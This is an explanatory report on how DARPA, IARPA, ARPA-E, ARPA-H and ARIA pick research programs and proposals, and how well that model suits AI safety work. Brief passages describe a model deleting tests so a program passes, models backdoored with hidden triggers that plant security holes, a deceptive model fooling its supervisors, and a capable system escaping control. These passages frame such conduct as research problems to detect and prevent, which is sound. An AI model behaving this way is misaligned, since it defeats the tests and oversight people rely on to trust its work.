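# How Mission Agencies Choose Research Problems, and Whether Their Choices Advance AI Safety

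## What mission agencies are and how they fund research

A mission agency is a public body that funds research to reach a stated practical goal, such as national security or cheaper energy. The best known is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which since 1958 has paid universities and companies to work on technical problems that its staff pick. The US government has since copied this approach for intelligence, energy and health, and the United Kingdom has a similar agency. Under the approach, called the ARPA model, technical experts join the agency for a few years, design research programs, choose the teams and manage the work closely.

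Most public funding for university science works differently from mission agency funding. For most of its grants, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invites proposals across broad fields, asks outside experts to score them (peer review) and funds the best ones. Applicants choose the question and decide most changes to the plan after the money arrives. A mission agency starts with the result it wants. It publishes a problem, often with a numerical target, and teams compete to solve it. NSF also runs some directed programs, and some mission agencies hold open calls.

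Staff must be able to measure progress toward a program's goal. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) argues that the ARPA model fits technologies that exist but that few people have explored, in fields where private firms would not bring them to market unaided. It suits neither basic research, which scientists do without a practical end in view, nor the steady improvement of mature products. The paper's example of a poor fit is the US National Institutes of Health's BRAIN Initiative, which aims to revolutionize the understanding of the human brain. Nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain, so nobody can set a target for next year. A program that aims to understand how an AI model works would have the same problem unless its designer found something to measure.

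### Five agencies

DARPA began as ARPA a few months after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, to protect the United States from further technological surprises. It sits inside the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) but outside the military services, and it funds only outside teams. DARPA lists six technical offices and a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September; the President requested $5.039 billion for 2027. In 2018, when the budget was near $3 billion, Azoulay and colleagues put the number of program managers at roughly 100, which gave each manager about $30 million a year to award.

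The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) was set up in 2006 and 2007 and does similar work for the US intelligence agencies. Its budget is secret. The ODNI, which oversees IARPA, publishes only the total requested for all national intelligence, which is $81.9 billion in *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). In Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps*, Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said testing and evaluation took about a quarter of a program's budget, or some $2.5 million a year for a typical unclassified program. That implies a total of around $10 million a year per program. Program managers serve terms of three to five years, according to IARPA's *Our Program Managers*.

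A 2007 statute authorized ARPA-E, the agency for energy research, which received its first money in 2009. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows ARPA-E's budget falling from $460 million in fiscal 2025 to $350 million in 2026. The request for 2027 is $200.3 million, with a staff of up to 63. When Azoulay and colleagues wrote, ARPA-E had around 15 program directors, its name for program managers. Every three years, it holds an open call for energy ideas that fall outside the programs its staff have designed.

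ARPA-H, which funds health research, was created in 2022. Its *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026) reports a fiscal 2026 budget of $1.5 billion, 132 staff and more than two dozen programs so far, run by managers who serve three to six years. The administration wants to cut the budget to $945 million in 2027. It requested the same amount a year earlier, but Congress appropriated $1.5 billion.

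The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) formally opened in January 2023. DSIT, the government department for science, plans to give it £220 million in 2026/27, rising to £400 million in 2029/30. ARIA's program directors work within broad areas that the agency calls opportunity spaces, and ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?* lists mathematics for safe AI among them. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, previously ran a program and then an office at DARPA.

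### The four elements of the ARPA model

Azoulay and colleagues (2018) reduce the ARPA model to four elements: organizational flexibility, program design by the agency's staff, discretion in choosing projects, and active project management. They worked from DARPA and its energy counterpart, ARPA-E. The evidence about DARPA is limited. To their knowledge, only two academic researchers have ever had access to its internal archives, and much of what outsiders know therefore comes from interviews. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, part of a 2017 review of ARPA-E, describes much the same features, but this is weak corroboration because Azoulay and his three co-authors all took part in that review. The review committee wrote that an agency without these features could still succeed and that an agency with them could still fail.

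ARPA-E and DARPA are organized flexibly, so they can move people and money faster than the departments they belong to. ARPA-E's director reports straight to the Secretary of Energy, and DARPA has only one layer, the technical offices, between its program managers and its director. Both agencies hire outside the civil service rules, at better pay and for fixed terms. Both can also sign "other transaction" agreements, which let the parties write their own terms on matters such as intellectual property. However, flexible rules do not guarantee varied hiring. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) summarizes a new National Academies evaluation, which found that ARPA-E's hiring has drifted toward late-career people and those from national laboratories, and that a large majority of its program directors have never worked at a startup.

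At ARPA-E, program directors serve three-year terms and design their own programs after they arrive. A new director spends up to 18 months talking to researchers and holding workshops in search of "white space," a promising technical area that neither industry nor other funders are working on seriously, and then pitches a program to the agency's leaders. A typical program might split $30 million among ten teams. Its target is often a single number. GRIDS, a 2010 program on electricity storage, considered only concepts with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, which the industry later adopted as a benchmark. Leaders influence the choice of programs mainly through hiring. If they want a program on advanced geothermal energy, they recruit a geologist, who may or may not propose one. An agency that wanted more work on AI safety could do the same.

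Managers with discretion over projects can overrule reviewers' scores. DARPA managers can pick teams without any outside peer review. ARPA-E collects outside reviews but treats them as advice, and about half of the projects it funded between 2009 and 2015 would have been rejected if it had selected them by score. Azoulay and colleagues defend the practice, arguing that review panels tend to mark down novel ideas. Managers also shape the teams themselves. When ARPA commissioned the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, the program manager Robert Taylor passed over the large contractor Raytheon for an assembled team that included the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, which he thought a better "cultural fit". This discretion also lets managers fund personal favorites. Peter Highnam, a former IARPA director, used to warn managers there against funding their "pet rocks", according to Trajectory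 Magazine.

Active management keeps the agency in control after it has awarded the money. ARPA-E's teams report every quarter, and its program directors revise budgets, schedules and milestones (agreed technical results due by a set date) and sometimes cancel a project. Some evidence favors giving scientists more freedom. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, backs "people, not projects" and lets its scientists change direction as they like. Azoulay and two co-authors found in 2011 that those scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified ones whose government grants came with fixed aims. The 2018 paper argues that under the ARPA model the manager does the exploring, trying out directions and tolerating failures, while the funded team carries out its part. If that is right, the results depend heavily on who the manager is.

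The paper also suggests that the elements work best together. A manager who can choose projects freely but can't redirect them afterward may do worse than one who can do both. Azoulay and colleagues base this hypothesis on an analogy with research on business practices, and they say that nobody had tested it on public research programs.

### One manager's term at DARPA

*DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* (Ranka, 2019) is an insider's account of being a DARPA program manager. Jinendra Ranka came to the agency's Strategic Technology Office in 2008 from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as a scientist with little management experience who had never worked directly on a DARPA program. Ranka went through intensive vetting by the office and an interview with the agency's director, and became a program manager three weeks later.

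DARPA hires managers for their ideas, on a first contract of two years, without approving any program in advance. Approval can take weeks, months or even years. During that time the manager studies why present methods fall short and what the physics allows, and works out at least one possible solution in enough detail to estimate cost and time. Often the manager pays for a "seedling", a quick study to see whether the idea is worth taking seriously. The manager must also answer a standard set of questions about the proposed program, which George Heilmeier wrote when he was DARPA's director in the mid-1970s.

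The process speeds up once the director approves. The manager spends about a month writing a public call for proposals. Teams then have 45 to 60 days to reply, and a good proposal takes several people about a month of work. The manager and a group of government experts spend about two months evaluating the proposals, and contracts take another three. Ranka estimates that the whole process after approval takes about six months, although these steps add up to closer to eight unless some overlap.

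Ranka compares the manager from then on to the program's chief executive, finance chief and technology chief combined, and the directors of the agency and the office to its board. The directors can end the program, order a change of direction or add money. Ranka estimates that 5 to 10 percent of programs meet their goals and reach users. DARPA calls the others failures only if the manager misunderstood the problem, set poor goals or neglected the risks. This standard is forgiving, and the people who apply it have usually been program managers themselves.

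Ranka left DARPA in 2013 after five years, where managers usually stay three to five. According to Ranka, DARPA projects typically run for four to six years, so a manager who needs a year to win approval may well leave before the work ends, and newcomers have to manage programs they did not design. Program directors at ARPA-E have even less time. After 18 months of design, a director on a three-year term has 18 months left to oversee projects that last about three years.

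Tyler McQuade's career is one example of what a program manager may do next. McQuade, a chemistry professor, joined DARPA as a program manager in 2013, became deputy director of an office, and left in 2017 for a professorship and a job as chief technology officer at a drug-manufacturing institute. McQuade returned in August 2025 as deputy director of the whole agency, according to DARPA.

### Looser and stricter periods at DARPA

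DARPA has not always worked as Ranka describes. In the 1960s, under the director Jack Ruina, managers had wide autonomy, accepted unsolicited proposals and could carry unspent money into the next year. The Vietnam War and a new legal requirement that military research have a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function pushed the agency toward applied work. Heilmeier, director from 1975 to 1977, emphasized milestones and go/no-go reviews, which decide whether a project continues. In the 1990s DARPA returned to early-stage research, broad calls and choosing the right people. Tony Tether, director from 2001, reversed course again. Teams that missed a go/no-go milestone lost their funding, and the share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers fell by half.

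Budget changes do not explain these swings. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* shows that the agency's budget barely changed between fiscal 1996 and 2021, from $3.59 billion to $3.50 billion at 2021 prices. Under every director, funded teams have also had to report on their progress each quarter.

Nobody has shown which approach produced more. The ARPANET came out of the permissive 1960s, and the first stealth aircraft took shape under Heilmeier's stricter management. Anyone who proposes to copy DARPA therefore needs to specify which approach they mean. Strict milestones are easiest to write where people already know what progress looks like, as when a team must prove a given piece of software correct. They are much harder to write where researchers still disagree about what to measure, as they do in much of AI safety.

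### Safety research, capability research and the line between them

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. For example, a new training method might let a model repair faulty programs it could not repair before. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, including harm their makers did not intend. If a model is asked to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests instead, learning to detect this behavior and train it away is safety research.

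Interpretability methods are used to find out why a model behaves as it does, often by studying its internal workings. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, researchers might trace which internal signals led to the rejection, then alter one to see whether the decision changes. Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification. Engineers could prove, for example, that an insulin pump's software never orders more than a set dose in an hour, whatever buttons the patient presses. If the specification gave the wrong dose, the proof would still succeed, but the pump would be dangerous. Such a rule is far harder to write for a chatbot, because nobody has a precise mathematical definition of a harmless answer.

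Safety research and capability research are defined by their purpose, but the same work can serve both purposes. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to give dangerous advice and better at following instructions, which customers pay for. When interpretability researchers discover why a model makes a mistake, its developers learn where to improve it. A proof checker used to find software faults can also grade thousands of a model's attempts at mathematics without human help, and a developer can train a stronger model on those grades. When work funded on safety grounds makes AI more capable, the gain is called capability spillover.

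In defense research, safety and capability can be hard to separate, even in theory. A system that mistakes fewer civilian trucks for military ones endangers fewer bystanders and is also a better weapon. An official sorting such proposals can read what each applicant claims to intend, but applicants know what the funding call rewards and will describe their work accordingly.

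## How a research problem becomes a program

Before anyone can apply to a mission agency for funding, a program manager has to decide which problem to fund. Managers often start looking for that problem before they are hired. By 2017, nearly all of ARPA-E's new programs began as ideas that candidates pitched in their job interviews, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E*. In the early 2000s, DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, which covers the agency's more basic research, also expected candidates to pitch program ideas. Managers already at the agency coached the candidates, and DARPA's director often sent them away with more questions to answer before deciding whether to hire them, as Cheney and Van Atta report in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*.

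### From white space to a pitch

A new program at ARPA-E starts with what the agency calls a deep dive into one energy topic. Staff read the literature, visit universities and companies, commission studies and publish requests for information, in which they ask technical questions that anyone can answer. One of the first program directors spent six months canvassing people who work on electricity grids. Staff are looking for white space, and the National Academies describe two kinds. In one, a technology exists but nobody is funding its next stage of development. In the other, a useful capability is just beyond what anyone can now do, and directed funding might make it possible.

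Program directors check that an area is empty by asking colleagues elsewhere in the Department of Energy who else is working on it. One said that "you know you're on the right track if you get blank stares." Bad ideas get blank stares too, so this check cannot establish whether an empty area is worth entering. Others may also make progress in an area before a program gets to it. ARIA had set aside £18 million for adapting AI models but moved it to other work because the leading models improved faster than it had expected, as its program director, Nora Ammann, explains in *Safeguarded AI*.

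The program director then invites researchers, engineers and business people to a workshop. They discuss how well current technology performs and what performance target would be ambitious but within reach. Some guests are likely to apply for the funding later, which gives them a reason to keep the target low. ARPA-E faces the same problem after it picks its teams, because they tend to propose milestones they are confident of meeting. The agency pushes for harder ones.

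If the idea survives the workshop, all the other program directors debate it. The agency calls this "constructive confrontation", a phrase it took from Intel. Former program directors told the National Academies that the worst response to a first pitch was for nobody to challenge it. The program director then revises the plan and asks the agency's director to approve it. By then up to 18 months have passed, so a program director typically creates only one program. The 2026 evaluation that Lowry summarizes recommended that ARPA-E adopt performance measures that reward risk taking and also keep its investments aimed at gaps in energy technology.

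A DARPA manager needs approval for a program from both the head of a technical office and the agency's director, according to Windham's *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* (2019). The main criterion is whether DARPA can make a significant difference, and a successful seedling study can help persuade them. Benjamin Mann, a mathematician who came from the NSF in 2004, wanted a program on topological data analysis, which looks for patterns in the shape of large data sets. The seedling found patterns that existing methods had missed, which persuaded Tony Tether, then DARPA's director, to approve a program lasting several years.

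Other DARPA programs start higher up. The stealth aircraft began in 1974 with Chuck Myers, an official in the office of the Secretary of Defense, who wanted a combat plane that radar could barely detect. DARPA gave the idea to a recently hired manager, Ken Perko, who asked aircraft companies for proposals and paid some of them for small studies. DARPA did not invite Lockheed, which it did not consider active in tactical aircraft, but Lockheed asked to take part without payment and went on to win the contract. Heilmeier, DARPA's director at the time, refused to go ahead without the Air Force's backing. The Air Force doubted the plane's value and agreed only after a deal that protected the funding of its existing programs. A safety program could easily face the same two problems, because the team with the best answer may not be on the first list of invitations and the intended users may not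 want the result.

Cheney and Van Atta studied nine cases and concluded that DARPA has no single process for creating programs. Managers' own ideas tend to drive the more scientific offices, while senior officials have more say in the offices that build whole military systems. They picked cases that were easy to find information on, relied on one interview for most of them, and drew many from years when Congress or a forceful director had unusual influence. Their study is therefore good evidence that programs can be approved through several routes, but it doesn't show which route leads to the best choice of problems.

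ARIA does more of this work in public. A program director first chooses an opportunity space, which ARIA's *How we work* defines as an area that matters greatly to society, that researchers have explored too little for its potential, and where new people or resources could change what is possible. The director collects comments from researchers and then publishes a thesis proposing a program. A program has to aim at a capability that would change people's view of what is possible or valuable, could bring very large social and economic returns, and would probably not come about without ARIA. Programs cost between £10 million and £100 million each, according to ARIA's *Applicant guidance*, and the agency also gives "opportunity seeds" of up to £500,000 to projects outside them.

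### The eight Heilmeier questions

DARPA and many of its imitators test a proposed program with Heilmeier's eight questions. To show what the questions demand, this section applies them to an imaginary program for detecting flaws planted in AI models. Someone who tampers with a model's training can teach it to behave normally until it meets a trigger, a secret signal that makes it misbehave. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code unless a user's files contain a certain phrase, in which case it leaves a security hole. IARPA has run a real program on this problem, called TrojAI. The questions are slightly shortened from DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*.

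1. *What are you trying to do? Use no jargon.* The program would produce a test that tells a buyer whether anyone has secretly taught an AI model to misbehave.
2. *How is it done today, and what are the limits?* Testers try many inputs and watch for odd behavior, or they search the training data for signs of tampering. Trying inputs fails if nobody hits on the trigger. Searching the data is impossible for a buyer who never gets to see it.
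3. *What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed?* Teams would study hundreds of models, some clean and some with flaws that the agency had planted, and look inside them for traces that the flawed ones share.
4. *Who cares, and what difference will it make?* Banks, hospitals and armed forces use models that other people built. They could reject a tampered one before installing it.
5. *What are the risks?* The test might recognize only the kinds of flaw that the agency planted. Attackers could also study a published test and learn to evade it.
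6. *How much will it cost?* Six teams at $1.5 million a year for three years would cost $27 million. If independent testing takes a quarter of the whole budget, as Matheny said it did at IARPA, the total is $36 million.
7. *How long will it take?* Three years. Companies would release new kinds of model throughout, so the agency would have to keep adding to its collection.
8. *What are the mid-term and final "exams"?* Halfway through, a team's test must catch 80 percent of the flawed models in a hidden set and wrongly flag no more than 5 percent of the clean ones. At the end the figures are 95 percent and 1 percent, and the set includes kinds of flaw that the teams have never seen.

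A manager could settle the cost and schedule in an afternoon. Explaining why the approach should succeed is much harder, because nobody knows in advance whether flaws planted in different ways leave similar traces. A seedling could help by paying one team a few hundred thousand dollars to build a detector for one kind of flaw and test whether it also catches another kind.

The risks are hard to state because the program has an opponent. A battery's chemistry does not change in response to engineers' tests, but an attacker can read the program's papers and change tactics. An exam the agency writes in advance therefore cannot cover the flaws attackers find in response to it.

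The numbers in the final exam can mislead, even though they make it look like the most solid answer. Suppose one model in a thousand on a public download site has a planted flaw. Among 100,000 models, a test that passed the exam would catch 95 of the 100 flawed ones. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so more than nine in ten warnings would be false, and buyers would soon ignore it. A false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent would cut the false warnings to about ten. But to be 95 percent confident of a rate that low, the agency would have to run the test on about 30,000 clean models with no false alarms. A manager who chose the exam by asking what buyers need would have to budget for those runs.

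### What the questions leave out

The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?* collects the views of former staff of several ARPA-style agencies on whether to change the list. Vincent Sabio, a former DARPA program manager, would add a question about the problem itself, because the existing questions cover only the program's goal, and a team can reach that goal without solving the problem. In the imaginary program, the goal is to detect planted flaws, but the problem is that people install models whose makers they have no reason to trust. A tamper-proof record of who trained each model, and on what data, might solve more of that problem for less money.

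When Matheny ran IARPA, he added a question about how outsiders might misperceive or misuse a program, and ARPA-H later adopted it. The program on planted flaws would need a good answer, since it would produce hundreds of tampered models and knowledge about which flaws are hardest to find. ARPA-H also asks how a program will make its results accessible to everyone. John Garofolo, who managed an AI program at IARPA, later revised the list at the US standards institute, NIST, to include the consequences of not pursuing an idea. That question bears on additionality, the share of funded work that would not have happened without the funding. If AI companies are about to build the same detector for their own use, the agency's $36 million would add very little.

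There is also a case for leaving the list alone. Sabio, who proposed one of the additions, calls the list "timeless in its simplicity." Bob Douglass, a former DARPA manager, sees the questions as a first filter, after which leaders can consider legal, ethical and safety matters. Joshua Elliott, another former manager, thinks the purpose is to make people think and revise, and that no list will suit every program. Adam Russell, formerly of DARPA and ARPA-H, would let each agency add questions but wants it to apply the resulting list consistently.

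Douglass's order works for most of these matters but poorly for misuse, because considering misuse can change the program's design. An agency that did so at the start might keep the tampered models on its own computers and have the teams send in their detectors, but if it waited until after approval, it might already have promised every team a copy of the models. For AI safety programs, the misuse question belongs on the list that a manager answers before approval.

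### When the ARPA model fits

A research problem can have good answers to the Heilmeier questions and still be a poor fit for the ARPA model. Azoulay and colleagues set three conditions for using the model: the mission must have measurable goals, the technology must be young with plenty of room to improve, and the market must be failing to put ideas into use.

Measurable goals are numbers that a manager can track throughout a program. The model example is ARPA-E's target of $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity for GRIDS, its storage program, which had $34 million for 12 projects. A battery at that price that survives 5,000 charges adds two cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour it delivers, before losses and interest, so a power company can easily see why the target matters. Teams with quite different chemistries can compete on it, and the program director can check every quarter whether a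 team's projected cost is falling. In 2017, a trade magazine headline still compared the prices of another battery maker, Eos Energy Storage, with $100.

Even this goal relied on a projection, and a laboratory's estimate of what its battery will cost in mass production may be wrong. A low price also means little if the battery wears out after 500 charges, since the battery then adds 20 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. ARPA-E's solar program MOSAIC, announced in 2014, set several limits at once. One type of panel had to capture more than 30 percent of the sun's energy, cost less than $125 per square meter to produce, be thinner than 2.5 centimeters and lose less than 1 percent of its performance a year.

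Azoulay and colleagues describe a technology's development with an S-shaped curve of performance against research effort. Progress is slow at first, then fast, and levels off as the technology matures. They think the ARPA model works best near the start of the curve. They treat scientific understanding as something a project may need along the way, never as its goal. The National Academies separated understanding from application less sharply, placing most ARPA-E projects where basic and applied research meet.

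The market condition concerns what happens to a good idea after it leaves the laboratory. A new energy product needs a lot of capital and must immediately compete with established suppliers. The Department of Energy (2025) describes ARPA-E's projects as too early in their development for private investors. In defense, secrecy rules may stop a firm from selling its invention to anyone else. Drug development has fewer such obstacles, because start-ups can take a drug through early trials and sell it to a larger company. ARIA's requirement that a result be unlikely without its help resembles the market condition. ARIA's criteria do not require a measurable goal, although its program directors set clear technical goals for the teams they fund, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026).

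### Three safety problems

| Problem | Measurable goals | Young technology | Failing market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving software correct | Meets | Meets, where AI writes the proofs | Partly meets |
| Explaining a model's decisions | Fails until someone builds a good test | Meets | Partly meets |
| Ensuring that a system more capable than its overseers pursues the intended goals | Fails, except through stand-in tests | Partly meets | Meets |

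Proving software correct comes closest to the storage example. A computer either accepts a proof or rejects it, so an agency can count what its teams have proved and what each proof cost. A GRIDS-style goal might be to prove a certain class of software correct for less than it costs to test thoroughly. The count is of little use if the specification is wrong. Ammann expects that once AI agents produce proofs in bulk, people will most need to check the specifications and the assumptions around them. Formal verification is decades old and would not count as young by itself, but proof tools designed for large numbers of AI agents are new.

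Companies can now produce software with AI far faster than anyone can check it, and users bear much of the loss from security holes, which is a market failure. But AI companies have their own reasons to make models better at writing proofs, because automatic checking gives them cheap training data. An agency would add more by paying for better ways to write and audit specifications, which benefit AI companies less directly.

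Like the BRAIN Initiative, research on explaining a model's decisions lacks anything to measure. An agency can partly solve this by training models to take hidden factors into account, such as a loan applicant's postcode, and scoring teams on the share of those factors they identify. Teams might become good at this and still miss habits that a model picked up in ordinary training.

The agency could also score teams on their predictions. A team would explain why a model rejected a loan application and predict which changes would reverse the decision. A team could cheat by training a copy of the model, which would predict well without explaining anything, so the agency would have to give the written explanation to an outsider and score the outsider's predictions. The technology is young, and although AI companies pay for research on their own models, a rejected borrower has no practical way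 to buy an explanation from the bank's supplier.

The hardest of these problems is to ensure that a system more capable than its overseers pursues the intended goals. The overseers cannot reliably judge its work, so they cannot measure its success. Researchers use a substitute called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. Suppose people without medical training answer 50 percent of a set of medical questions correctly, and doctors answer 90 percent. The untrained people then supervise a model that knows more medicine than they do, without help from doctors, and together they reach 74 percent. This closes 24 of the 40 points between the two groups, or 60 percent of the gap, and an agency could set a target for that figure. But the test works only because the doctors know the right answers, and a model trying to deceive its supervisors might behave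 quite differently.

Methods for supervising today's models could improve a great deal, but nobody has shown that they will work on a system that outperforms its overseers at everything. Ammann notes that AI already writes code at superhuman levels in some settings, so researchers have narrower cases to study. The market condition is the easiest to meet, because companies have too little reason to guard against a very capable system escaping control. They profit from systems that do as they are told, but most of the damage from an escape would fall on people outside the company.

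Azoulay and colleagues would presumably reject problems that lack a measure. DARPA has been less strict. After the program on topological data analysis, Mann started another to establish fundamental mathematical principles in biology, a goal with no obvious measure. One program proves little about whether the ARPA model helps with such goals. A stronger objection to rejecting these problems is that a problem can become measurable. Somebody had to decide that cost per kilowatt-hour was the right measure for storage, and for many safety problems nobody has yet done the equivalent work.

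An agency can pay for that work first. Windham notes that DARPA often follows one program with another if the early results are promising. A manager could spend a year and a small budget on some teams that build tests for explanations and others that try to pass those tests without explaining anything. If the tests held up, the agency could launch a full program with milestones. The condition is therefore a sound rule for when to start spending heavily, but too strict for deciding which problems an agency should take on. For systems more capable than their overseers, even a good test would cover only questions somebody can already answer. A program could set targets for those questions, and the rest of the problem is better suited to grants that let researchers choose their own direction.

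## How program managers choose among proposals

Mission agencies usually receive more proposals for a call than they can fund. ARPA-E selected 31 percent of the full proposals for its targeted programs between 2009 and 2015, according to Goldstein and Kearney's *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024).

Suppose the imaginary program on planted flaws can fund one more team and has two proposals to choose from. Three reviewers have scored each proposal from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. The first proposal, to try a new method of finding flaws, scored 5, 5 and 1. The second, to improve an existing tool, scored 4, 4 and 3.

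### Ranking by average, lowest or highest score

Both proposals average 3.67, so ranking by average score produces a tie. An agency that ranks by lowest score picks the improved tool, which no reviewer strongly dislikes, while one that ranks by highest score picks the new method, which has two enthusiastic backers.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life sciences research, ranks proposals by their average reviewer score. It funds them from the top of the list down until the money runs out, and departs from that order only about 5 percent of the time (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader 2023, *Choose Your Moments*). This favors proposals that all the reviewers like, especially when money is tight. For example, if a proposal needs an average of at least 4.67 to win, one that two reviewers rate 5 will lose if a third rates it below 4.

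If proposals are ranked by their highest individual score, one can win funding even when reviewers disagree sharply about it. IFP, a US think tank, wants agencies to try "golden tickets," which let one reviewer win funding for a proposal that the others would turn down. The Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges Explorations already looks for proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supports. The drawback is that one mistaken reviewer can get a bad project funded.

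None of these rankings reflects why the third reviewer gave the new method a 1. The reviewer may have spotted a fatal error, or may simply prefer a rival method. The main argument for leaving the choice to one informed person is that a manager can read the comments, ask the team to reply and consider who the reviewer is.

### Leaving the choice to a manager

According to *DARPA Reviewing*, an undated slide from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, DARPA uses no outside peer review, and its program managers recommend the reviewers, who usually come from the Department of Defense or the national laboratories. In the process the slide describes, reviewers sort proposals into "selectable" and "not selectable," and the manager then funds some of the selectable ones.

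DARPA's *Soliciting, Evaluating, and Selecting Proposals under Broad Agency Announcements and Research Announcements* (2024) sets out the current rules. Every call must list at least three criteria: scientific and technical merit, contribution to DARPA's mission, and a realistic cost. Reviewers write a report on each proposal and do not have to compare proposals with one another. The program manager then recommends the proposals that best serve the program, considering the reviews, the available money and the program's overall balance. A manager can therefore turn down a well-reviewed proposal because another team is already trying the same approach.

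The recommendation must represent the manager's "independent judgment," but the director of the technical office makes the final decision. The director can accept the recommendation, ask for more work, choose differently or withdraw the program's funding.

ARPA-E asks for short concept papers first, then encourages some applicants to submit full proposals. Reviewers from universities, industry and government score these on impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Applicants can reply to the reviews before the program director recommends which proposals to fund. The agency's director makes the formal selection and nearly always follows the recommendation. Staff are free to ignore the scores, so researchers can compare the staff's choices with the highest-scoring proposals.

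### What ARPA-E's program directors chose

Goldstein and Kearney made that comparison with the agency's internal records. They had review scores for 1,216 proposals to 33 programs, with an average of three reviews per proposal, and early results from 165 projects that ended in 2015 or earlier. They left out ARPA-E's open calls, where several program directors choose together.

For each program, they counted the funded proposals and set a cutoff at the score that would have admitted the same number. BEEST, a program on batteries for electric vehicles, funded 9 of 74 proposals, so its cutoff was the ninth-highest score. They classed funded projects below the cutoff as promoted. They repeated this for each proposal's average, lowest and highest scores. They also calculated how much a proposal's chance of selection rose with each extra point of score, and how much it would have risen if ARPA-E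 had followed the ranking.

| Ranking rule | Share of funded projects that were promoted | Rise in chance of selection per point, actual | Rise per point if ARPA-E had followed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 55% | 19 percentage points | 47 percentage points |
| Lowest score | 52% | 8 percentage points | about 40 percentage points |
| Highest score | 47% | 17 percentage points | 42 percentage points |

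Program directors clearly paid some attention to the reviews, since about 69 percent of the funded projects would have been promoted if the directors had ignored the scores entirely. But 28 percent of the funded projects would have been rejected under all three rankings, and only 27 percent would have been selected under all three.

The 55 percent figure probably exaggerates how often program directors went against the reviewers, because it counts a project just below the line the same as one at the bottom of the list. The scores for a single proposal typically had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 0.74 points. With only three reviews, the average is uncertain by about plus or minus 0.4 points, so many proposals near the line could have landed on the other side with different reviewers.

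Goldstein and Kearney also found that program directors favored proposals on which reviewers disagreed. Among proposals in the same program with the same average score, each extra point of standard deviation was associated with a chance of selection 13.7 percentage points higher. The new method's scores of 5, 5 and 1 have a standard deviation of 2.31, compared with 0.58 for the improved tool. This difference gives the new method an advantage of about 24 percentage points, so if the improved tool had a 31 percent chance of selection, the new method would have about 55 percent.

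Few real proposals divide reviewers this sharply, so a more typical advantage would be about 6 points. The estimate also has a wide margin of error, so the advantage in the example could be anything from almost nothing to more than 45 points. When Goldstein and Kearney excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews, for which a standard deviation means little, the coefficient was no longer statistically significant.

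The evidence that program directors discounted a single hostile review is firmer. Once Goldstein and Kearney controlled for the highest score, the lowest made no detectable difference, while each extra point on the middle score was associated with a 16-percentage-point higher chance of selection. A program director who funds the new method is therefore siding with two reviewers against one, which is a milder use of discretion than the word "promoted" suggests.

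Scores for impact and technical merit predicted selection, while scores for the team's qualifications and management plan predicted it weakly or not at all. Program directors also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others with the same average score. If one reviewer in three used the word, the chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher. But Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words, and only 2 percent of reviews contained "creative," so the result could be luck.

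In interviews, several program directors said they set the scores aside and read the comments. They also wanted a mix of technical approaches, and a reviewer who sees only a few proposals cannot judge that mix.

### How promoted projects performed

Of the 165 completed projects, 45 percent had produced at least one scientific paper, 42 percent a patent application and 32 percent some sign of market interest, such as private investment or a new company. Promoted projects did about as well as the others on all three measures when Goldstein and Kearney compared projects within the same program, led by the same type of organization, and adjusted for award size.

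There were two exceptions. Projects with a low minimum score were 14 percentage points less likely to have led to a patent application and 11 points less likely to have produced any of the three results. The study made 15 such comparisons, so one or two might look significant by chance, and the gap in patents accounts for part of the other gap. Still, at least one reviewer objected strongly to each of these projects, and the objections may sometimes have been right.

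With only 165 projects, the study could also have missed large differences. Projects promoted on average score were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have produced a paper, but given the margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. "About as well" therefore means only that the study found no clear difference.

Even a precise finding of equal performance would not show that program directors choose better than a ranking would. They turned down higher-scoring proposals to make room for promoted projects, and Goldstein and Kearney had no data on what happened to the rejected proposals. The study's findings are also correlations, so program directors may have responded to the reviews or to something else about the proposals that correlated with them. Papers and patents are early signs of success, and a new energy technology can take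 decades to prove useful.

Kearney is an investor with The Engine Ventures, which backs some companies funded by ARPA-E, and so has an interest in the agency's reputation. The study began as consulting work for the 2017 National Academies review, so that review's favorable account of ARPA-E's selection does not independently confirm the study's findings. Still, it was the first quantitative study of how individual discretion changes what an agency funds. It provides good evidence that ARPA-E's staff used their discretion, but weak evidence that they used it well.

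### The case for peer review

Peer review draws on several experts, who are harder to bribe or pressure than one official. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* reviews the evidence and concludes that peer review also has some power to predict results. Goldstein and Kearney recount three studies of NIH grants that reached different conclusions. Li and Agha (2015) found that better-scored grants led to more papers and citations over nearly 30 years. Fang and colleagues (2016) reexamined the same grants and found that scores predicted results only near the very top. Lauer and colleagues (2015) found no link between scores and results at one NIH institute.

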